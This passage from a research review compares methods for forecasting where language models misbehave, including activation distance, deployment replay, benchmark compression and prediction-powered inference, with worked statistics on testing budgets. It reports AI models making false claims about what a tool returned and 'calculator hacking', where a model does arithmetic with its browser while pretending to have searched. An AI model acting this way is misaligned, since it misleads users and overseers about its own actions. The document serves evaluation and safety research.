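Some models do not fit the shared line. After training on extreme sports, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 for medical questions, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. A developer who applied the other models' line to OLMo would expect unsafe medical advice to rise much faster with training than it did.

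The grading instructions also have to stay the same. Of 547,156 answers about medicine and home repairs, 25.4 percent counted as unsafe under the researchers' main grading instructions, but only 4.3 percent did under the stricter definition of misalignment from Betley and colleagues. The rates followed a line under each definition, but a line fitted under one can't be used to convert rates measured under the other.

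The main limitation is that every pair of topics needs its own line, and to fit one, a developer must already have measured several fine-tuned models on both topics. For the 12,000 contexts in the earlier example, the developer would have to test a set of models in all 12,000 before the method could reduce testing for the next model. Mukherjee and colleagues also varied only the topic in their experiments on unsafe advice and sycophancy. When they trained a model to answer questions about English passages and tested it in other languages, they did find approximate lines across languages for accuracy. Their results don't show whether a disposition such as refusal follows similar lines from English to Swahili or from chat to tool use.

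### Replaying real conversations

For OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The model awaiting release then wrote the next reply. Automated graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content or false claims about what a tool had returned. The forecast for each kind was the share of replies that contained it. After release, the same graders measured the true rate in new conversations.

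The study uses about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. A random sample of traffic contains contexts in roughly the proportions people use them in, so nobody has to list the contexts or measure how similar they are.

Replayed conversations also look much less like tests than ordinary evaluations do. When asked to tell tests from real conversations, GPT-5.2 classed at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

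Across 60 combinations of release and misbehavior, the forecasts had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with the true rates on a logarithmic scale. Williams and colleagues also tested whether the method could predict if a misbehavior would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the rate of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method was right in 12 (92 percent), while a baseline that used prompts known to have caused problems in earlier models was right in seven (54 percent).

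The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some misbehaviors are over a hundred times more common than others, and the common ones tend to stay common from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for assuming that the rates had not changed since GPT-5.2. The replay did not beat that assumption overall on the score the researchers had chosen in advance.

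The replay was more useful for misbehaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In eight of those 11 cases, its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. For example, false claims about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, and the replay's forecast was 198.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its web browsing tool while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. GPT-5.2's old rate, 11.0, would have been a better guess.

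### Errors that don't come from the prompts

To find out why forecasts missed, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. This let them separate two sources of error:

- The environment error is the difference between GPT-5.4's rate when replayed on its own conversations and its rate in real use. The prompts come from the same traffic, so the difference comes from the replay setup, for example from tools that work differently.
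- The prompt error is the difference between GPT-5.4's rates when replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations and on its own. The setup is the same, so the difference comes from what users wrote and what the earlier model had already answered.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed answers and the software that serves real users. They have since fixed this difference.

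The distance between a model's activations on old and new prompts can at best detect the prompt error, which was the smaller problem in the worst cases. If the prompts are the same but a tool later returns something different, the activations at the end of the prompt will also be the same. The distance could reveal a difference that appears in the text, such as a missing tool description, if the developer recorded activations in both setups. Williams and colleagues did not measure activations, so all of this is an inference from their breakdown of the errors.

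Making the environment realistic is hardest for agents, because their tools depend on files and services that keep changing. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers used a language model to simulate the tools. They then gave a second model one real and one simulated ending and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool results and read-only services.

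Deployment simulation can cover a context that nobody has deliberately tested if people already used an earlier model there. It can't cover a hospital's new prescribing tools before anyone has used them. Rare contexts are also difficult. A language that makes up 0.1 percent of traffic would contribute 700 conversations to a sample of 700,000. A failure as common as calculator hacking would be expected 0.25 times in those 700 conversations, so it would probably not appear. Williams and colleagues report rates for the traffic as a whole, which can be accurate even when the estimate for one small language is far off.

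Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations.

### Predicting test scores from other test scores

Benchmark compression predicts a model's score on a large set of tests from its results on a small part of them. Many of these methods use item response theory, which comes from human exams and estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each test-taker from past answers. The chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the two:

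chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the ability, δ is the difficulty, and α is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. With α = 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73 percent chance of answering correctly.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) estimated several abilities for each model, instead of one, in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They used the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions, and chose each new question based on the model's earlier answers. After 16 questions, they could predict a model's accuracy on 112 tasks it had not taken, with an average error below 7 percentage points. Favoring questions with short inputs and answers reduced the text needed for predictions this accurate from 141,000 tokens to 22,000.

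Those 112 tasks were new to the model, but the researchers knew how difficult each question was because other models had already taken them. In a context where no model has been tested, the difficulty of the questions is unknown.

The same limit applies to methods that skip whole benchmarks. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with more than three quarters of the table empty. Two numbers per model explained most of the variation in the scores. Using this pattern, they recovered the known scores from five well-chosen benchmarks with a median error of 3.93 points. That figure somewhat understates the error, because they chose the five benchmarks using the same table and counted them as predicted without error. In a stricter test on 27 models, they used only scores from models released earlier and five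 scores from the new model, and the median error was 4.83 points.

These methods work because capabilities tend to rise together, so a model that is strong in mathematics is usually strong in coding too. Dispositions may not vary together as simply. Models that refuse a harmful request in chat often carry it out through a tool, so refusal in one setting can be a poor guide to refusal in another, and 16 questions may not be enough to map a model's refusals.

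Forecasts based on past models can also fail when a new model works differently from them. Ling and colleagues report that the advantage of such methods can shrink when new models are much stronger than the old ones, and that testing a random sample of questions can then do about as well.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used transcripts of easy problems that models had solved to predict how the models would do on harder ones. The best method had a language model compare transcripts in pairs. For models released in late 2025 and early 2026, its error was 5.3 times smaller than the error from giving every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. But when calibrated on models from late 2024, the method underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the previous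 half-year's average in four of ten half-year tests.

A developer would run the same risk by fitting a line that predicts behavior from activation distance in one model and reusing it for the next model.

### Forecasting a test that nobody has run

One rival method forecasts scores without any results from the new context. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, gave language models a written description of a test and asked what GPT-4 or GPT-4o would score on it. The descriptions left out the test's name and all results. On results published in 2025, GPT-5's forecasts had an average error of about 15 points, compared with 23 points for predicting the average score every time. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.62 with the true scores. GPT-5 was better at ordering parts of the same test by difficulty than at predicting their exact scores.

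Park and colleagues also tried forecasting from similarity, using text embeddings to find the tests with descriptions most similar to the target test's and averaging their known scores. The error was 21.2 points and the correlation was only 0.22. Embeddings of written descriptions also did badly at predicting transfer between values. Neither result is direct evidence against using activations, which can reflect how the particular model processes an input. But the results suggest an easy-to-run baseline for any activation method: describe each context to a strong language model and ask where the behavior is most likely to fail.

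Other forecasters first run the model on the input they are making a prediction about. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained models to read one reasoning transcript and predict how often the original model would repeat its answer. This could reduce the need for repeated runs, but it still requires the first one.

### The methods side by side

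The accuracy figures in this table come from different tasks, models and measures of error, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What it needs first | What it forecasts | Main cost | Best reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation distance | Prompts from each context, plus measured behavior in a few contexts to forecast a rate | An order of contexts, including untested ones | One pass through the model per prompt | Spearman −0.73 for emergent misalignment, over groups of up to 20 prompts |
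| On-the-line prediction | Several models' rates on both topics, and the new model's rate on one | The new model's rate on the other topic | Fine-tuning and testing many models | Median R² on a new model of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers |
| Deployment simulation | Recent real conversations and realistic tools | Rates of misbehavior across all traffic | Generating and grading very many replies | Correlation of 0.91 on a log scale |
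| Item response theory | Many models' answers to every question, and the new model's answers to a few | Scores on tests that other models have taken | Full testing of the earlier models | Average error below 7 points from 16 questions |
| Completing a table of scores | Published scores of many models, and a few for the new model | Scores on benchmarks already in the table | Running about five benchmarks | Median error of 4.83 points on newly released models |
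| Forecast from a description | A written description of the test | The score on a test that nobody has run | One query to a strong language model | Average error of about 15 points |

None of these studies compares activation distance with on-the-line prediction, deployment simulation or benchmark compression on the same contexts. The closest comparison is Liu and colleagues' experiment on values, where transfer measured in one model predicted transfer in another better than activations did, even when the training method differed. When measurements from a similar model are available, they will probably give better forecasts than activations.

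Activation distance is more clearly useful where no such measurements exist, and it might help on-the-line prediction there. If topics farther from the training data had lower or shallower lines, a developer could estimate the line for a new topic from its distance. Testing this in Mukherjee and colleagues' setup would require only the activations for topics whose lines they have already fitted. But they tested unsafe advice on only five new topics for each training set, which is too few to establish a correlation unless it is very strong. A convincing test would need dozens of topics, and preferably some new languages and tools.

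## How much testing can the distance save, and how should it be used?

A developer might use the distance to estimate an average, such as how often the model refuses dangerous requests across all the contexts where people use it, or to find the contexts where it fails to refuse. A moderate correlation helps little with estimating the average but considerably more with finding the failures.

### Estimating an average from fewer contexts

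Suppose a developer has 12,000 contexts and measures refusal in a random sample of them. By luck, the sample may contain too many contexts that lie close to the training data. The developer can compute the distance for all 12,000, so they can see this and correct for it:

estimate = average rate in the sample − β × (average distance in the sample − average distance in all contexts)

Here β is the change in the refusal rate per unit of distance. If the model refuses 60 percent of the time in the sampled contexts, their average distance is 0.40 instead of 0.50, and refusal falls by 50 percentage points per unit of distance, the estimate is 60 − (−50) × (0.40 − 0.50) = 55 percent.

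Statisticians call this a regression or control-variate estimator. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, give the proof that it saves tests. For any fixed β, the correction averages out to zero over repeated samples, so it adds no bias. The variance of a corrected rate is

Var(rate) − 2β × Cov(rate, distance) + β² × Var(distance)

This variance is smallest when β = Cov(rate, distance) / Var(distance), where it equals (1 − r²) × Var(rate). The number of tests needed for a given precision shrinks in the same proportion, so the share of tests saved is r².

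The share of tests saved is the square of the correlation, so moderate correlations save much less than their size suggests. A correlation of 0.45 saves about 20 percent of the tests, and one of 0.72 saves about half. Cutting the tests to a tenth requires a correlation of about 0.95.

The developer has to estimate β from the sample. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) reports that the correction helps as long as β has the right sign and is less than twice its best value. Outside that range, it makes the estimate worse. The developer also needs to measure the distance for many more contexts than they test. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018), an early use of the method on language systems, explains that without such extra measurements, the plain average is the best available estimate.

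Random sampling saves most of the testing, even without the distance. If the true refusal rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, a random sample of 400 contexts, about 3 percent of the 12,000, estimates the average rate to within about two points with 95 percent confidence. Using the distance as well would reduce the sample to about 320 contexts if its correlation with the refusal rate is 0.45, and to about 190 if the correlation is 0.72.

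The saving also depends on how many responses the developer samples in each context. If the rates average 50 percent and the developer samples 1,000 responses in total, the standard error of the average is about 1.6 points with one response in each of 1,000 contexts, compared with 6.5 points with 100 responses in each of ten. But a single response is a very noisy measure of a context's rate. A correlation of 0.72 with the true rates falls to about 0.29 with single yes-or-no responses, and the saving drops from half to 8 percent. For estimating averages, the distance is therefore mainly useful when each additional context takes a lot of work to set up, as when someone has to build a working set of tools.

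### Why published correlations don't fit the formula

The formula requires the Pearson correlation between distance and behavior across the contexts the developer is sampling. None of the well-known results gives exactly this correlation.

For emergent misalignment, Li and colleagues report an average Pearson correlation of −0.72, slightly weaker than the Spearman figure. Each of their points averages up to 20 prompts. For single prompts, the corresponding correlation is roughly −0.23, which would save 5 percent of the testing rather than the half that −0.72 seems to imply.

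Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.45 over pairs of values, pooled across 49 separately trained models. A developer usually has one trained model and wants to know how its behavior varies across contexts. The correlation within one model could be higher or lower than the pooled one.

The 0.72 from Zhao and colleagues is an average Pearson correlation in which each data point is one of 15 training prompts, with its own fine-tuned model. Halving the tests would therefore mean halving the fine-tuning runs needed to estimate how narrowly a behavior stays confined on average, which few developers want to know.

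So a developer has to measure the correlation on their own contexts, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 20 contexts give a correlation of 0.45, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.74, so the saving in testing could be anywhere from almost nothing to 55 percent.

### Valid intervals from a poor forecast

An estimate for a safety decision needs an honest margin of error, even if the distance turns out to be a bad guide. Prediction-powered inference provides one. It combines a cheap forecast for every item, called a proxy, with real measurements on a random sample:

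estimate = average forecast over all items + average of (measurement − forecast) over the sample

The first term takes little work to compute but may be biased, and the second term estimates that bias and removes it. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) describes a software library for the method and its many variants. With a large enough sample, the confidence interval is valid even if the forecast is poor, though a poor forecast makes it wider. A refinement, PPI++, multiplies the forecast by a weight estimated from the data, and this weight falls toward zero if the forecast is useless. When the forecast is a linear function of the distance, PPI++ amounts to the regression estimator above.

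In language-model evaluation, the proxy is usually a second model that grades answers. Merad and colleagues tested this on R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations with AI assistants in which experts had marked risky behavior. The grading model labeled 65.5 percent of the conversations risky, compared with 52.5 percent for the experts, and its verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.59. Combining 100 expert labels with the model's verdicts on all the conversations gave estimates as precise as 143 to 157 expert labels alone would have given. Intervals computed from the model's verdicts alone nearly always missed the true rate.

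Zhou and colleagues measured how many human judgments a grading model could save when people compare two chatbots' answers. GPT-4 saved about 12 percent. Across all the graders they tried, the saving ranged from 5.7 to 24.8 percent and was highest for a small model they had fine-tuned on earlier human judgments. The saving predicted from the correlation closely matched the observed saving, so a developer can estimate it from a small sample before committing to the method.

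These results suggest that activation distance may save only a little testing. A saving of 12 percent corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.35, even though GPT-4 had read both answers, and the distance uses only the prompts. But the distance doesn't require generating any answers, so a smaller saving in measurements might still be worthwhile. Merad and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues did not try distances as proxies.

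Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that PPI++ can do worse than the plain average of the measurements when the sample is small and the correlation is weak. To avoid this with normally distributed data, the correlation has to be at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of measured items. With a correlation of 0.23, PPI++ would therefore do worse than the plain average if fewer than 21 contexts were measured. Merad and colleagues suggest using the standard intervals with at least 50 measured items and a resampling method with fewer.

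The measured items must also come from the same population as the unmeasured ones. Merad and colleagues say practitioners violate this assumption most often, typically by using labels collected earlier. Refusal rates from last year's traffic, or from the previous version of the model, can't correct a forecast for the current model on this year's traffic.

### Finding the contexts that fail

An average can look fine while the model fails badly in a few contexts. Suppose a developer has 200 contexts, and the model fails in ten of them. The developer ranks all 200 by predicted risk, tests the top 40 and finds seven of the ten failures.

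Forty contexts chosen at random would have contained two failures on average, and a random sample would need 140 contexts to contain seven on average. The ranking can do this much better than random testing without an extraordinary correlation. If distance and behavior follow a joint normal distribution and the failures are the worst 5 percent of contexts, a correlation of about 0.62 is enough to find seven. At 0.72 the developer would find about eight. At 0.45 the developer would find between five and six, which is still more than twice as many as random testing, even though that correlation saves only a fifth of the tests needed to estimate an average.

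But three failing contexts remain among the 160 that nobody tested. How much this matters depends on the harm. If the failure is a clumsy refusal of an ordinary question, the developer can fix the seven known contexts and wait for complaints about the others. But suppose each context handles a million conversations a month, and in a failing context the model gives a seriously dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations. Fixing seven of the ten failing contexts would reduce the number of dangerous answers from 1,000 a month to 300.

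Failures this rare are also hard to see in the contexts the developer tests. With 100 responses in a context, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 1 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 30,000 responses per context, or 1.2 million for the 40 risky contexts and six million for all 200. The distance can reduce the number of contexts to test, but each one still needs just as many responses.

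Some failures are too rare to appear in any of the test prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, studied a method that forecasts these worst cases by scoring how close the model comes to failing on each test prompt and extending a line through the highest scores. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models. They argue that a better forecaster won't help when a model's behavior on ordinary prompts reveals little about how it will behave on very unusual ones, so they fine-tuned models to make the worst cases more predictable. In their two main test settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60.

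### Why some contexts that look safe still need testing

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the three missed contexts. If the cause is something the distance hardly reflects, such as a small cue in the prompt, testing further down the same ranking will be an inefficient way to find them. A random sample of the 160 low-risk contexts doesn't depend on the ranking. The table assumes that a test always reveals whether a context fails.

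| Low-risk contexts tested at random | Chance of finding at least one of the three | If all pass, the number of failures still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | up to 20 |
| 60 | 76% | up to 6 |
| 100 | 95% | up to 3 |

Twenty clean results are therefore weak evidence that the low-risk group is safe. Twenty tests would reveal a ranking that has failed completely, but not one that misses a few contexts.

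The random sample also lets the developer estimate the overall failure rate without bias. The failure rate in the 40 riskiest contexts is 17.5 percent, far above the true overall rate of 5 percent. The developer should therefore count the seven failures found there and scale up the random sample to estimate how many of the 160 low-risk contexts fail. If one of the 20 random contexts fails, the estimated total is 7 + 160 × (1/20) = 15 failing contexts, and if none fails, it is seven. Over many possible samples, the estimate averages ten, the correct number, but any single estimate from so few tests is rough.

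### An order of work

The developer should first decide exactly what counts as the behavior and who judges it. The evidence for this step is strong, since the rates of unsafe answers in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments depended heavily on the grading instructions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a reported misalignment rate also depends on the training data, the model and the training setup, and that a good measurement must distinguish misalignment from a loss of capability. The regression estimator corrects for errors in the distance but not for errors in the judge. The grading model in the R-Judge study was off by 13 points, so people should also label a random sample of the answers.

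Next, the developer should divide the measured contexts into a calibration set and a held-out set, and choose the layer, token position and type of distance using only the calibration set. Calibration is needed because the best layer differed between models in Li and colleagues' study, and even between two experiments on the same model. The held-out set is needed because a measure can look predictive by chance. If someone tries ten independent measures on 20 contexts and none is related to the behavior, the best one will still show a correlation of about 0.35 in the expected direction, on average.

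Related contexts, such as English and German versions of the same questions, belong on the same side of the split, because separating them makes the held-out check too easy. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, audited small classifiers that predict safety from activations, and found that their apparent advantage depended on the evaluation protocol and the choice of baselines. In a later study, they kept related content together and chose the classifier using training data alone. A classifier given only the prompt then predicted whether a Llama model's response would be unsafe with an AUROC of 0.983. A developer who has enough graded responses for calibration should therefore also consider training such a classifier, which may predict the behavior better than a distance does.

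The held-out set should include some kinds of context that the calibration set lacks, such as tool use if the calibration set varies only the language. The evidence for this comes from image classifiers, where Guillory and colleagues found that lines fitted on one kind of shift often failed on another.

### Simple baselines

On the held-out contexts, the distance has to beat predictions that are easier to make. Three are worth trying every time:

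- The distance between text embeddings of the prompts, which doesn't use the model's activations. If Liu and colleagues' correlations for embeddings of example answers and for activations (0.35 and 0.45) were Pearson correlations, the savings would be 12 and 20 percent.
- The open-endedness of the prompts, as scored by a language model. It tracked distance closely for three of Li and colleagues' four datasets.
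- The behavior rate before the latest training. This requires tests of the earlier model, but the developer often has them already. In OpenAI's study of simulated deployment, the previous model's rates predicted the new model's rates about as well as the simulation did overall.

The developer should fit the baselines first and then measure how much the distance adds. If the baselines explain 40 percent of the variation between contexts and adding the distance raises this to 50 percent, the unexplained part falls from 60 to 50 percent. The distance then saves a sixth of the tests still needed after fitting the baselines, regardless of how strongly it correlates with transfer on its own.

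Such gains are often too small to confirm. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a model's activations to predict which physics problems would expose its reliance on shortcuts. A classifier trained on the activations had an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a simple measure of the model's uncertainty. With 135 groups of problems, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Adding activations to a combination of the other predictors raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the confidence interval for that gain also included zero. A developer with only 20 held-out contexts can expect to detect only a much larger advantage.

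### Dividing up the tests and checking again

Advice on how to divide the testing budget rests mostly on reasoning. A sensible plan tests the contexts that the forecast ranks as riskiest, every context where a failure would be severe regardless of its rank, and a random sample of the rest. If adding the distance to the baselines doesn't improve predictions on the held-out contexts, the developer should rank contexts by the baselines alone.

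Some evidence supports the random part and grouping contexts by category. Ling and colleagues list random coverage and paired human checks as safeguards against a misleading proxy. The R-Judge study divided the conversations into their five fields, such as finance and programming, and gave more labels to the fields where the grading model's verdicts varied most. This method produced the narrowest valid intervals and did slightly better than choosing the conversations where the grading model's reported certainty was lowest.

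After every round of training, the developer should recompute the distances and measure some contexts again, because Zhao and colleagues found that earlier training can change how widely a later behavior spreads. The ranking of contexts may carry over to a different model better than the exact rates do. Liu and colleagues found that similarities between values, computed from activations, had an average correlation of 0.84 across different base models and training methods. The developer can therefore use an old ranking as a first guess, but should still take new measurements.

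Checking also has to continue after release, but repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If each weekly check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one passes 50 percent by week 14. Merad and colleagues' library includes intervals that stay valid however often someone looks at the data. They are based on a running average, so they take longer to detect a sudden change after a long stable period.

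### Counting the whole cost

In the example with 200 contexts, testing everything with 100 responses each takes 20,000 graded responses. Testing only the 40 riskiest contexts and 20 random ones takes 6,000, a saving of 70 percent. If the developer also used 30 other contexts for calibration and 20 for the held-out check, the total rises to 11,000 and the saving falls to 45 percent.

The value of those 9,000 responses depends almost entirely on the kind of test. If they are short chat answers, grading them costs about $9, at a tenth of a cent each, which is less than the value of the time needed to set up the forecast. Agent tests cost far more. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that running three leading models once through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, cost $715 to $935 per model in June 2026. At $1.43 to $1.87 per task, 9,000 agent runs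 would cost about $13,000 to $17,000.

Shi and colleagues also reduce testing by stopping an agent's run once its outcome is clear from its behavior so far. This eliminated 13 to 26 percent of the steps and predicted the outcomes with 89 to 97 percent accuracy. A developer could combine this with a distance forecast, which reduces the number of contexts to test. However, their predictor learns from many earlier agents' runs on the same benchmark, and it predicts success at a task rather than a disposition such as refusal.

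Calibration can easily use up the whole saving. If a developer needs 400 contexts to estimate an average and the correlation is 0.45, the distance saves about 80 of them, which a separate set of 80 calibration contexts would cancel out. The slope β doesn't require a separate set, because the developer can estimate it from the same random sample with negligible bias, as Zhou and colleagues confirmed. Choosing the layer and distance does require one, so a developer who can test only a few contexts may do better to fix both in advance, such as a middle layer and centroid cosine distance, and accept a somewhat weaker correlation.

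Calibration takes far more work when it requires fine-tuning new models. A forecast of where one finished model's behavior will appear can use that model alone. But Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models to learn how distance relates to spread across training runs. Liu and colleagues trained 49 models for each of their eight sets of results and tested them on 11,188 scenarios, which comes to about 550,000 responses per set if each model responds once to each scenario. A company that repeatedly trains similar models could reuse the calibration for many releases, provided that the relationship holds from one release to the next.

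Ling and colleagues' general rule is that a cheap signal is worth using only if it costs much less than the tests it replaces, counting every scan of the data and every call to a judge. The same rule applies to activation distance, but scans are the small part of its cost. The prompts may cost more, and using the distance doesn't reduce the cost of writing or collecting them, because it requires prompts even from contexts the developer never tests.
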